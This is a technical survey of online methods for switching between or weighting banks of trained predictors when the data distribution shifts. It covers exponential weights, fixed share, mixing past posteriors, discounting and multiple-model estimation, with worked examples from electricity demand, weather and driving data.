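# Switching between specialised predictors online when the data distribution changes

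## The problem: several trained predictors and an unknown regime

Electricity grids, weather services and robots depend on predictors. A predictor is a function, usually fitted to past data, that takes an input and forecasts some outcome. It tends to lose accuracy when new data no longer resemble the data it was fitted to. One remedy is to keep several predictors, each fitted to a different setting, and decide at each step which to rely on, based on their recent accuracy. A *regime* is a period or setting in which the data come from one stable distribution. A *predictor bank* is a set of trained predictors, also called *experts*, each suited to one regime. The *selector* is the rule that picks one expert or mixes their forecasts. The current regime is unknown, so the selector has to infer it from the inputs, the errors or both. Errors become informative only after some bad forecasts have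 been issued.

### A forecast that failed in March 2020

Électricité de France, the country's main electricity supplier, forecasts demand with generalized additive models, which are regressions that add up smooth curves for temperature, time of year and similar inputs. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) fits such a model to national demand from 2012 to August 2019 and tests it through the first lockdown. The model's forecasts were off by 1.39% on average between September 2019 and 15 March 2020, and by 4.83% in the month from 16 March. The root-mean-square error rose from 1,085 to 2,961 megawatts. The model kept forecasting too much demand because its coefficients were fitted to weekdays when offices were open, and weekday consumption during lockdown followed a Saturday pattern.

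The same team then combined twelve forecasts, weighting each by its past performance, and reduced the average error in the first month to 2.54%. Most of the twelve models were re-estimated throughout the lockdown, so this figure does not show how much a bank of fixed predictors would help on its own. One of the twelve treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error was 6.09%, worse than the failing model's, but removing it raised the combination's error to 3.01%, because its underestimates of demand had offset the others' overestimates.

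### Changes in the inputs and changes in the outcomes

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a predictor was trained on and the data it now receives. The joint distribution of the input $x$ and the outcome $y$ factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change. A change in $p(x)$ alone is an input shift (also "covariate shift" or "virtual drift"), in which unfamiliar inputs appear but the outcome depends on the input as before. A change in $p(y\mid x)$ is an outcome shift (also "concept shift" or "real drift"), in which the same input now leads to a different outcome.

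The lockdown was mostly an outcome shift, since demand was lower for the same date and temperature. A weather benchmark comes closer to an input shift. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained models on autumn-to-spring measurements from tropical, dry and mild climates and tested them on early-summer measurements from snowy and polar climates. The root-mean-square error for temperature rose from 1.60 to 2.60 °C, and accuracy in classifying precipitation type fell from 66.7% to 44.5%.

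Outcome shifts usually happen because the input leaves out something that matters. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes their prevalence in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, whereas in image recognition people label the same picture the same way everywhere and input shifts dominate. In the French case, the missing variable was whether people could leave home. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that outcome shifts were the most prevalent. A selector that works from inputs alone has no information about a cause the inputs don't record.

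A predictor's change in average loss splits along the same line. Let $Z_0(x)$ be its average loss at input $x$ under the old relation between inputs and outcomes, and $Z_1(x)$ its average loss there under the new one. Let $E_0$ and $E_1$ average over the old and the new inputs. The decomposition in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) is then

$$E_1(Z_1)-E_0(Z_0)=\underbrace{E_1(Z_0)-E_0(Z_0)}_{\text{input shift}}+\underbrace{E_1(Z_1-Z_0)}_{\text{outcome shift}}.$$

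The split requires $Z_0$ at the new inputs, but if the old regime never produced such inputs, there is no old relation to compare with. This happens, for example, when a model with no polar training data is used to predict polar weather. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of outcome shift is ill-defined in such cases and proposes a replacement.

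An input shift can be detected before any outcome arrives by comparing new inputs with old ones, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting the shift does not show how it affects the model. An outcome shift may leave no trace in the inputs, and only realised outcomes can reveal it. Prediction errors are therefore the natural evidence for an outcome shift, and they are the evidence that matters for a bank of predictors that differ in how they map the same input to an outcome.

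Prediction errors are imperfect evidence. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) induced each kind of shift separately in eleven datasets and trained eight types of classifier on them (*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning with Concept Drift*). Accuracy fell under both kinds in nearly every combination, so a rise in error does not identify its cause. They also proved that a rising error reliably indicates that retraining would help, provided the best achievable loss stays constant. If the task becomes harder, errors can rise even though no better model exists. This probably happens to some extent in the weather data, where always guessing the most common precipitation type scored 37.9% on the familiar climates and 30.0% on the shifted ones. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) proves that the relation between inputs and outcomes can also change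 without changing the error rate. For example, a predictor that always forecasts 20 has the same squared error whether the true average is 19 or 21.

### The protocol

Selection from a bank of $N$ predictors runs in a loop. At each step $t$:

1. An input $x_t$ arrives.
2. The predictors return forecasts $f_{1,t},\dots,f_{N,t}$.
3. The selector either picks one predictor, $I_t$, or sets weights $w_{i,t}$ that are non-negative and sum to one, and issues the mixture $\sum_i w_{i,t} f_{i,t}$.
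4. The outcome $y_t$ arrives.
5. The selector scores the forecasts, here by squared error, $\ell_{i,t}=(y_t-f_{i,t})^2$.
6. The selector updates its weights or its choice, and step $t+1$ begins.

The choice in line 3 can use the current input but only past errors, so a selector that relies on errors alone always uses the old regime's weights at the first step of a new regime.

*Online Aggregation of Trajectory Predictors* (Tong, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used this loop to forecast the movement of road users around a self-driving car. The bank held predictors trained on Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas, and the outcome was the road user's true position at the next time step. On data from Pittsburgh, which none of the three had been trained on, the weight moved to the Boston predictor. Outcomes can come later than line 4 implies. In *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for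 Tracking Unknown Dynamics with No Regret* (Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas, 2026), a drone chasing a moving target forecasts several steps ahead, and each forecast can be scored only after the target has made those moves. In customer or credit data, the outcome may arrive months later or never.

Line 5 covers two cases. Under *full feedback*, the selector observes the losses of all the predictors, $\ell_{1,t},\dots,\ell_{N,t}$, once the outcome is known. Under *bandit feedback*, it observes only the loss of the predictor it used, $\ell_{I_t,t}$. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) gives the example of buying advice from one expert a day and never learning what the others would have said. Under bandit feedback, the selector must sometimes use a predictor it estimates to be worse, to find out how well that predictor is currently performing.

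Pure forecasting allows full feedback, since tomorrow's temperature is the same whichever forecast went out, but this requires running all $N$ predictors. Bandit feedback arises when only one predictor can be run per step, or when the forecast drives an action that changes the outcome. Control is the standard example of the second case, because a different controller would have put the machine in a different state. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) recovers full feedback in control when the system's dynamics are known. The method subtracts the part of the observed movement that the dynamics account for, which leaves the effect of the disturbance, such as a gust of wind. It then simulates every other controller under the same disturbance and evaluates the cost function for each. This depends on the model of the dynamics and on learning the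 cost function after each step.

### The running example

Take a bank of two. At every step predictor B's forecast lies $d$ above predictor A's. In regime A the outcome is A's forecast plus Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1; in regime B it is B's forecast plus the same kind of noise. Suppose regime A is active. Then

$$\ell_A=\varepsilon^2,\qquad \ell_B=(\varepsilon-d)^2=\varepsilon^2-2d\varepsilon+d^2 .$$

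The noise averages zero and its square averages one, so A's squared error is 1 on average and B's is $1+d^2$. Using the wrong predictor adds an average of $d^2$ to the squared error at each step. By symmetry, the same holds in regime B.

The errors also carry evidence about the regime. The standard measure is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is under one regime than under the other. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and 3 nats correspond to odds of about 20 to 1. A Gaussian density with standard deviation 1 is proportional to $e^{-\ell/2}$, so

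$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid A)}{p(y\mid B)}=\frac{\ell_B-\ell_A}{2}=\frac{d^2}{2}-d\varepsilon .$$

Each step gives on average $d^2/2$ nats of evidence for the right predictor, with a standard deviation of $d$. This evidence is half the difference between the predictors' squared errors, so a wrong choice that adds little error per step also takes longer to detect.

| Gap $d$ | Extra squared error per step | Average evidence per step (nats) | Steps to 3 nats at that rate | Chance the wrong predictor looks better on one step |
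|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 24 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 31% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 16% |

The last column shows why a selector cannot just follow the latest error. Suppose regime A is active, predictor A forecasts 20 and predictor B forecasts 22. An outcome of 20.5 gives squared errors of 0.25 for A and 2.25 for B, which is 1 nat of evidence for A. An outcome of 21.3 is not unusual in this regime, but it gives squared errors of 1.69 and 0.49, which is 0.6 nats of evidence for B.

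Comparing predictors with one another also avoids part of the problem with monitoring a single error rate. If the noise doubles to a standard deviation of 2 while regime A stays active, A's average squared error jumps from 1 to 4, and anyone watching A alone would suspect a new regime. B's average squared error also rises by 3, so the average gap between them stays at $d^2$. However, the gap varies more from step to step, so a selector that still assumed a standard deviation of 1 would overstate its evidence by a factor of four.

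The example simplifies the problem in several ways. The bank always contains a predictor for the active regime, the noise is Gaussian with a known spread, and $d$ is constant, whereas in practice it varies with the input. Where two predictors agree, choosing the wrong one does not increase the error, and the outcome does not help tell them apart.

### Regret and switching regret

To judge a selector one needs a benchmark, since some error is unavoidable. *Regret* is the selector's total loss minus that of a comparator chosen in hindsight. In the simplest version the comparator is the best single predictor. With $\ell_t$ for the selector's own loss at step $t$,

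$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t-\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t}.$$

If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step approaches that of the best single predictor or falls below it.

How fast regret must grow depends on the feedback. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) states that, for bounded losses, the smallest regret any selector can guarantee against the worst possible sequence is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ under full feedback and $\sqrt{TN}$ under bandit feedback. With ten predictors and 10,000 steps, these are about 152 and 316, ignoring constants, and the gap widens quickly as the number of predictors grows.

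When regimes change, though, the best single predictor is a poor benchmark. Run the example for 100 steps with $d=1$, the first 50 in regime A and the last 50 in regime B. Either predictor on its own has an expected total loss of 150. A selector that uses A throughout therefore has no regret in expected terms, although it was wrong for half the run. *Switching regret* replaces the single predictor with the best sequence of predictors that changes at most $k$ times:

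$$R_T^{(k)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t-\min_{\substack{i_1,\dots,i_T\\ \text{at most }k\text{ changes}}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i_t,t}.$$

If the comparator may switch once ($k=1$), it can use A for 50 steps and then B, for an expected loss of 100. The selector that never switched therefore has a switching regret of 50. Herbster and Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Expert* (1998) uses this measure, comparing a selector's loss with that of the best division of the sequence into $k+1$ segments, each with one expert. *Impossible Tuning Made Possible* (2021) writes this regret as a sum of ordinary regrets, one for each segment.

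The limit on $k$ is essential because a comparator free to change at every step would pick whichever forecast happened to have the lowest loss given the noise. In the example with $d=1$, its loss would be about 0.60 per step, compared with 1.00 for the correct predictor, and no selector without hindsight could come near 0.60. Switching regret is therefore a useful target when regimes last much longer than a step, and it becomes less attainable as they shorten.

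### Origins and approaches

Four fields arrived at versions of this problem. Control engineers switched among candidate controllers for machines whose behaviour was uncertain, including in work on multiple-model control. Neural-network researchers built mixtures of experts, in which one network divides the inputs among others. Learning theorists asked what a forecaster with several experts can guarantee without assumptions about how the data arise. Motor neuroscientists proposed that the brain keeps several models of the body and of handled objects, and weights each model by how well it predicted the last movement. This work has produced five approaches. A selector can weight all the predictors by their past errors, or it can infer which regime is active and switch to that regime's predictor. It can use a *gate*, which estimates the regime from the current input before any error is available.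 It can treat the choice as a bandit or reinforcement-learning problem and learn from the results of its choices. The fifth approach replaces the bank of predictors with a single predictor that adapts as conditions change.

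## Weighting every predictor by its past errors

A selector can keep some weight on every predictor, move weight towards those with smaller errors, and issue the weighted average of all the forecasts, without deciding which regime is active. The main argument for doing so is a guarantee that, for any sequence of data, limits how far the forecaster's loss can exceed that of the best predictor in the bank (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016, *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*). Unlike a rule that declares a regime, weighting does not need regimes that are distinct and that the bank covers, and it carries on unchanged when the data drift slowly from one regime towards another.

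Some applications have no obvious regime to declare. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *AdaWeather* that recent neural weather models perform about equally well overall, but none is consistently best across variables, forecast horizons and weather conditions. Averaging also lets opposite errors cancel, as happened in the French lockdown forecasts, where a model that treated every day as a Saturday improved the combination despite its own large error.

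### Exponential weights

The standard method, also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, starts with equal weights $w_{i,1}=1/N$. After each outcome it multiplies every weight by a factor that shrinks with that predictor's loss, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

$$w_{i,t+1}=\frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_j w_{j,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{j,t}}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta>0$ sets how strongly one loss changes the weights. In the earlier example, the outcome of 20.5 gave squared errors of 0.25 for A and 2.25 for B, so a rate of $\eta=1/2$ turns equal weights into 73% on A and 27% on B. At this rate, each step changes the log of the ratio between the two weights by exactly the log-likelihood ratio of the running example. If the regime never changed, the weights would therefore be the probabilities of regimes A and B given the past errors.

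The regret bound follows from tracking one number. Let $L_{i,t}$ be predictor $i$'s total loss up to step $t$, and let $W_t=\sum_i e^{-\eta L_{i,t-1}}$, so that $W_1=N$. Each step multiplies $W_t$ by $\sum_i w_{i,t}e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}$. Define the *mix loss* of a step as

$$m_t=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}.$$

When the mix losses are added up, everything cancels except the first and last values of $W$. The last value, $W_{T+1}$, is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them. For every predictor $i$, then,

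$$\sum_{t=1}^T m_t=-\frac1\eta\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{N}\;\le\;L_{i,T}+\frac{\ln N}{\eta}.$$

For some loss functions, called *mixable*, there is always a single forecast whose loss is no greater than the mix loss, whatever the outcome. If that forecast is the one issued, the regret is at most $\ln N/\eta$, however long the run. Squared error is mixable if forecasts and outcomes stay within a known range. For a range from 0 to 1, *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) gives $\eta=1/2$ for the plain weighted average, so the regret is at most $2\ln N$, or 4.6 for ten predictors. Vladimir Vovk's method of combining the forecasts allows $\eta=2$, which lowers the bound to 1.2.

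Absolute error is not mixable, and the regret bound for such losses is weaker. In *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) use Hoeffding's inequality to show that if losses lie between 0 and 1, the weighted average of the predictors' losses exceeds the mix loss by at most $\eta/8$ per step. The regret is then at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta T/8$. Raising the learning rate $\eta$ shrinks the first term and increases the second. The bound is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. For ten predictors and 10,000 steps, this is about 107, or 0.01 per step.

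The noise in the running example is unbounded, so the bound for squared error does not apply directly. One can instead combine the two Gaussian densities in proportion to the weights and score the forecaster by the negative logarithm of the density it gave to the outcome. Its total loss then exceeds the better predictor's by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, on any data.

A fixed mixture can do much better than every one of its members, so the best single predictor may be too easy a benchmark. Dhanuka and colleagues weight whole mixtures of forecasts and compare the result with the best fixed mixture in hindsight. They score forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score, which measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the outcome. With $N$ predictors, $T$ rounds and outcomes between $a$ and $b$, their regret is at most $\tfrac12(b-a)(N-1)\ln T$ plus a constant. The bound grows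 with $T$, and roughly in proportion to $N$ rather than $\ln N$. On temperature forecasts for India, the method improved on existing ways of combining models.

### Recovery after a shift

Suppose the running example with $d=2$ runs for 100 steps in regime A. Each step adds 2 nats of evidence on average, so A's lead grows to about 200 nats and B's weight falls to around $10^{-87}$. If the regime then changes to B, each step takes about 2 nats off the lead, and the weights draw level only after about another 100 steps. For nearly all of that time the forecast is A's, which adds an extra squared error of 4 per step, or about 400 in total.

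The guarantee still holds, because the best single predictor also has an expected loss of 600 over the 200 steps. Raising the learning rate does not help, because it makes the lead grow and shrink faster by the same factor. A longer stay in regime A makes matters worse. After about 370 steps there, B's weight falls below the smallest number that double-precision arithmetic can represent. The computer rounds it to zero, and B can never recover unless the program stores the logarithms of the weights.

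Bousquet and Warmuth observed the same failure in a simulation with 20,000 experts and 1,400 steps. Every 200 steps a different expert became the accurate one, with an expected squared error of 0.0075, compared with 0.083 for the rest. Exponential weights settled on the first accurate expert and stayed with it, so the method later did well only in segments where that expert was the best again.

### Fixed share

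Herbster and Warmuth solved the problem with one extra line. After the exponential update, each predictor gives away a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, divided equally among the others. If $v_{i,t}$ is predictor $i$'s weight after the exponential update, then

$$w_{i,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,v_{i,t}+\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\,(1-v_{i,t}).$$

The method, called *fixed share*, still keeps one weight per predictor. With two predictors and $\alpha=0.01$, no weight can fall below 1%, so the odds in favour of A can't exceed 99 to 1, which is a lead of $\ln 99$, or about 4.6 nats. After a regime change, evidence of 2 nats per step erases this lead in two or three steps. The table shows the recovery from the maximum lead, assuming each step provides exactly the average evidence.

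| Step in regime B | Weight on B when the forecast goes out | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.92 |
| 2 | 8% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 39% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.01 |

The shift now adds about 9 to the loss, compared with 400 under exponential weights. Real outcomes scatter around the average, so the delay varies from one change to the next. The delay also depends on how far apart the predictors are. With $d=0.5$ and the same share, the weights take about 16 steps to become equal, although each wrong step then adds only 0.25 to the loss.

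For a mixable loss, Herbster and Warmuth's method has the following bound against any sequence of predictors that changes $k$ times in $T$ steps:

$$R\;\le\;\frac1\eta\left[\ln N+k\ln(N-1)+k\ln\frac1\alpha+(T-k-1)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\right].$$

Viewing fixed share as exponential weights applied to whole sequences of predictors explains the terms in the bracket above. In this view, each possible sequence, such as "A for 100 steps, then B", is one expert. Its starting weight is the probability of generating it at random, by choosing the first predictor uniformly and then, at every later step, changing to a randomly chosen other predictor with probability $\alpha$. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, describe this as a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state (here, the identity of the best predictor) changes at random over time.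 The derivation for exponential weights still applies, with $\ln N$ replaced by the logarithm of one over the sequence's starting weight, which is the bracket. Its first term comes from choosing the first predictor, and its second from choosing a new one at each of the $k$ changes. The third comes from the probability of making those changes, and is large when $\alpha$ is small because changes are then improbable. The fourth adds a small amount for each step at which the best predictor stayed the same, and rises with $\alpha$.

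The last two terms pull in opposite directions. For two predictors, 200 steps and one change, in nats:

| Share $\alpha$ | Largest possible lead | Bound on the regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 23.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.005 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

Exponential weights have a switching regret of about 200 nats in the same run. The best share is the number of changes divided by the number of steps at which a change could have happened, $k/(T-1)$, here 1/199. Judging from the table, setting the share somewhat too small matters little, and setting it much too large matters more. With the best share, the bound is of order $k\ln N+k\ln(T/k)$, which is small compared with $T$ when changes are rare. The bound is again weaker for bounded losses that are not mixable. Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, state it as $\sqrt{ST\log(NT/S)}$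 for $S$ segments, up to a constant factor.

Nobody knows $k$ in advance, but a share of $1/t$ at step $t$ doesn't depend on it and adds little regret. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that its regret over any interval that begins after the first step, compared with the best predictor in that interval, is at most $\ln(N-1)$ plus the logarithm of the interval's last step. In the example, where regime B runs from step 101 to step 200, this bound is 5.3 nats, slightly lower than the 5.6 for a constant share of 0.01. However, the largest possible lead keeps growing. After 10,000 steps it is 9.2 nats, and undoing it after a change takes about five steps.

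Adamskiy and colleagues also examined two other ways of adapting to change. One adds a new copy of every predictor at each step, and that copy competes only from then on. The other starts a new run of exponential weights at each step and weights the runs by their results. Both are fixed share with a share that varies over time. They then proved that fixed share, with some choice of shares, can match any method's worst-case guarantee on regret over intervals. This result covers only the worst case, and real changes may follow patterns that a better-informed rule can exploit.

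Hu (2026) attempts this in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*. The method keeps the fixed-share update but uses a Transformer, a type of neural network, to set how much weight to share after each step, which predictors receive it and how fast to learn. If the network sends a proportion $q$ of the shared weight to the predictor that does best next, the regret term for identifying that predictor falls from about $\ln N$ to $\ln(1/q)$. The method had the lowest average regret on each of seven kinds of simulated changing data, and its advantage grew with the size of the bank. It also came first on a household-electricity dataset. These gains depend on the history being informative about the next regime, but the general guarantee holds without that condition.

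The bound treats each predictor as a black box, which matters if the predictors keep learning. Koolen and van Erven give an example in which outcomes rise by 0.1 per step in some segments and 0.3 in others. Each expert is suited to one rate but estimates the current level from past data. An expert that learns from every segment gets a misleading estimate from segments with the other rate. Its loss is so much larger than that of an expert trained only on its own segments that Koolen and van Erven plot the two losses on a logarithmic scale. Predictors that stay fixed after training, as in the running example, don't have this problem.

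### Returning to an earlier regime

Fixed share treats every change as a change to an unfamiliar predictor, which is wasteful when regimes recur, as when weekday and holiday patterns alternate. Yoav Freund asked whether a forecaster could compete with a sequence that changes $k$ times but uses only $m$ of the $N$ predictors. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) splits the smallest possible regret into three parts: about $m\log(N/m)$ for finding the $m$ useful predictors, $k\log m$ for choosing among them at each change, and $k\log(T/k)$ for locating the changes. In the simulation above, with 20,000 predictors, three useful ones and six changes, fixed share needs about 69 nats to identify the right predictor in each segment, while identifying the three useful predictors once and then choosing among them takes about 33.

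Bousquet and Warmuth's method, *mixing past posteriors*, changes only where the shared weight goes. The posteriors are the weights $v_{i,t}$ that the exponential update produces at each step. The forecaster keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of each current weight and distributes the remaining $\alpha$ of the total in proportion to past posteriors. A predictor that did well in an earlier regime had a large weight then, so it keeps receiving some of the shared weight, while one that never did well receives almost none.

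The effect is clearest with many predictors. Suppose there are 1,000, with $\alpha=0.01$ and 2 nats of evidence per step, as in the running example. Under fixed share, an inactive predictor's weight can fall to about 0.00001, so it needs 11.5 nats of evidence to catch up, which takes about six steps. If the shared weight is instead divided equally among all past steps, a predictor that was dominant in half of them holds about 0.5% of the total weight. It then needs 5.3 nats, which takes three steps.

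In Bousquet and Warmuth's simulations, mixing past posteriors recovered as fast as fixed share when an expert became the best for the first time, and faster when an earlier expert became the best again. When ten experts took turns being the best for 200 steps each, fixed share did slightly better in the first round and clearly worse in the second and third. When segments of 200 steps alternated with segments of 50, the short segments ended before fixed share could shift its weight, and it did worse than plain exponential weights. Mixing past posteriors also shifted too slowly at first, but after about five short segments, the expert that was best in them had gained enough weight for the method to recover in time. No rule that relies on past errors can keep up with changes more frequent than this.

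The guarantee is less impressive than the simulations. Giving more of the shared weight to recent steps yields the better of the two bounds, but that bound includes the term for locating the changes twice. Over many changes, it therefore improves on the fixed-share bound only if the number of predictors exceeds roughly the average regime length, times $m-1$, times the logarithm of the run's length. For regimes of 200 steps and three useful predictors, that is several thousand predictors. A bank of ten trained predictors has little to gain, because identifying one of ten adds only 2.3 nats. This scheme also has to store past weights, although an approximation needs only about $N\ln t$ of them. Robinson and Herbster, in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, have since tightened the bounds with an algorithm whose running time grows only linearly.

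The low regret for returning to an earlier predictor also depends on having a finite bank. Assos and colleagues study comparators that move among a few points in a continuous space of $d$ dimensions, such as the possible coefficients of a linear model. Covering the space with a fine grid and treating each grid point as an expert gives a regret of order $md+k$, but the grid grows exponentially with $d$. The efficient methods they describe relearn from scratch after every change and have a regret of order $dk$. Assuming a conjecture about how hard it is to find a hidden pattern in a random network, they prove that no efficient algorithm can get much below $k\sqrt d$ in general, even when the comparator uses only two points. A bank of trained predictors avoids this difficulty because the computationally hard search took place during training.

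### Discounting old losses

The alternative to sharing weight is to forget old losses gradually. Discounted weights replace each predictor's total loss with a sum in which a loss from $s$ steps ago is multiplied by $\lambda^s$, for some factor $\lambda$ below 1, so roughly the last $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps matter. In the running example with $d=2$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the lead levels off at 20 nats instead of growing without limit, and it disappears about seven steps after a change.

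The size of the gap between predictors affects discounting and sharing differently. After a long stable period, discounted weights take about $0.69/(1-\lambda)$ steps to become equal whatever the gap, because a smaller gap reduces the old lead and the new evidence in the same proportion. A small gap instead causes errors during stable periods. With $d=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the right predictor leads by 1.25 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1.15, so the wrong predictor is ahead about 14% of the time. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 nearly eliminates these errors but lengthens the recovery to 69 steps.

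Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, show that the same conflict arises in general. In their bound, a longer memory lowers one term and raises another, and the length that balances them depends on how much the best combination of forecasts will move, which is unknown in advance. They therefore run several memory lengths in parallel and weight them by past errors, like any other experts. They tested this on French electricity demand from January 2019 to mid-January 2021, without giving the method any information about the lockdowns. They started with seven forecasting models trained on data up to 2018 and added 16 correction experts, each of which fits a linear combination of the seven forecasts to past outcomes. Fifteen of these have memories ranging from 20 to 5,000 days, and one has unlimited memory. The root-mean-square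 error was 34.7% lower than when they weighted the seven models alone.

Forgetting may account for only part of that gain. Weights that are non-negative and sum to one always produce a forecast between the lowest and the highest in the bank. If all seven models overestimate demand, as models fitted to ordinary weekdays would in a lockdown, every weighted average overestimates it too. This is the main weakness of weighting when the bank does not cover the new regime. The correction experts can forecast outside the bank's range because their coefficients need not sum to one and they include a constant that can absorb a sudden drop.

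### A test on driving data

Tong and colleagues provide the most direct test of weighting predictors trained in different places. Their Boston, Singapore and Las Vegas predictors have the same neural architecture and differ only in their training data. Each produces a probability distribution over future paths, and the weights combine the three distributions into one. The loss at each step is minus the probability density that the combined distribution gave to the road user's true next position.

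They first tried exponentiated gradient, which for this loss is the exponential-weights update, and found it too slow to be practical. They replaced it with Squint, an algorithm by Wouter Koolen and Tim van Erven. For each predictor, Squint adds up the *instantaneous regret*, which is the combination's loss minus that predictor's loss, into a total $R_i$, and adds up its square into a total $V_i$. The new weight is proportional to the starting weight times

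$$\int_0^{1/2} e^{\,\eta R_i-\eta^2 V_i}\,d\eta .$$

A predictor gains weight if it has beaten the combination, and more if it has done so consistently, since an erratic record raises $V_i$. The integral runs over a range of learning rates, so the user doesn't have to choose one. On data from Las Vegas, where the Las Vegas predictor should predict best, Squint moved the weight to it about 25 times faster than exponentiated gradient. That figure comes from one dataset and one setting of exponentiated gradient, with a learning rate that shrank with the square root of the number of steps. A higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

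The combination performed well in tests on new places. On Pittsburgh data, the weight moved to the Boston predictor, and the combination was more accurate than any of the three predictors and nearly as accurate as one trained on Pittsburgh data. On the Lyft dataset, collected by other vehicles, the weight moved quickly to the Las Vegas predictor, and the combination closely matched that predictor's accuracy.

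Tong and colleagues then added a fourth predictor that uses no training data. It generates possible manoeuvres and ranks them by a list of rules, starting with avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. It gives no measure of spread around each path, so they switched to a loss that measures the distance from the true position to the nearest of the ten most probable predictions. This loss is not convex, so the usual guarantees no longer apply. On the Lyft data, all three learned predictors did poorly by this measure, the rule-based one held up, and the weight quickly shifted to it. The combination therefore worked in a setting that suited none of the learned predictors, but only because it included the rule-based one. On Pittsburgh data, the weights never settled under the new loss, yet the combination had a smaller average displacement error than any single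 predictor.

The last experiment joined four datasets end to end, so that the data changed from Las Vegas to Boston at about step 25,000, to Singapore at about step 60,000 and to Pittsburgh at about step 130,000. They discounted Squint's totals with $\lambda=0.9999$, a memory of about 10,000 steps. Under the probability loss, the weight moved to the best predictor after each change, and the combination's accuracy stayed close to that of the best predictor throughout, although the algorithm had no information about when the changes would come. The experiment tested only infrequent changes, since each regime lasted at least two and a half times the memory. The accuracy curves are averages over 5,000 steps, which would hide a delay of a few hundred.

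Tong and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their method. Every predictor has to run at every step, which is computationally demanding on a vehicle even if graphics processors share the work, so they suggest using smaller networks as experts. They also combined only three or four predictors and leave sets of tens or hundreds to future work. Under bandit feedback, where only the chosen predictor can be scored, the update needs changes like those in Exp3.S, which *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (2026) traces back to fixed share.

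## Inferring the active regime and switching to its predictor

Control engineers, and later some reinforcement learning researchers, have preferred to estimate which hidden regime is active and act on that estimate, rather than use a weighted average, which doesn't require identifying the regime. One reason is that some outputs don't average well. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, averaging their commands leads to a collision. Another reason is that an identified regime can be linked to a matching controller, a store of past data or a rule about which regime tends to come next.

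### Several models, one of them true

The basic calculation dates from the early 1960s. Magill (1963), in *Optimal Adaptive Estimation of Sampled Stochastic Processes*, a Stanford report that led to a journal paper in 1965, considered a signal that comes from one of several known random processes. A switch connects the observer to one of them at random and then never moves. Magill proved that the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the separate estimates, each weighted by the probability that its process is the true one. Later work on motor control calls this probability a predictor's *responsibility*. Write $\rho_{i,t}$ for the responsibility of predictor $i$ after outcome $t$, and $p(y_t\mid i)$ for the probability density that predictor $i$ gave to that outcome. Then

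$$\hat y_{t+1}=\sum_i \rho_{i,t}\,f_{i,t+1},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\rho_{i,t-1}\;p(y_t\mid i)}{\sum_j \rho_{j,t-1}\;p(y_t\mid j)} .$$

Engineers at the time usually estimated the statistics of the signal first and then built the filter as if that estimate were correct. Magill objected that this may be best in the long run but not with a finite amount of data. In the running example, if predictor B has responsibility $p$, the average forecast has an expected extra squared error of $p(1-p)d^2$, whereas the more probable predictor alone has $\min(p,1-p)\,d^2$. With $d=2$ and even odds, these are 1 and 2. At 90% they are 0.36 and 0.40, so averaging helps mainly when the regime is uncertain.

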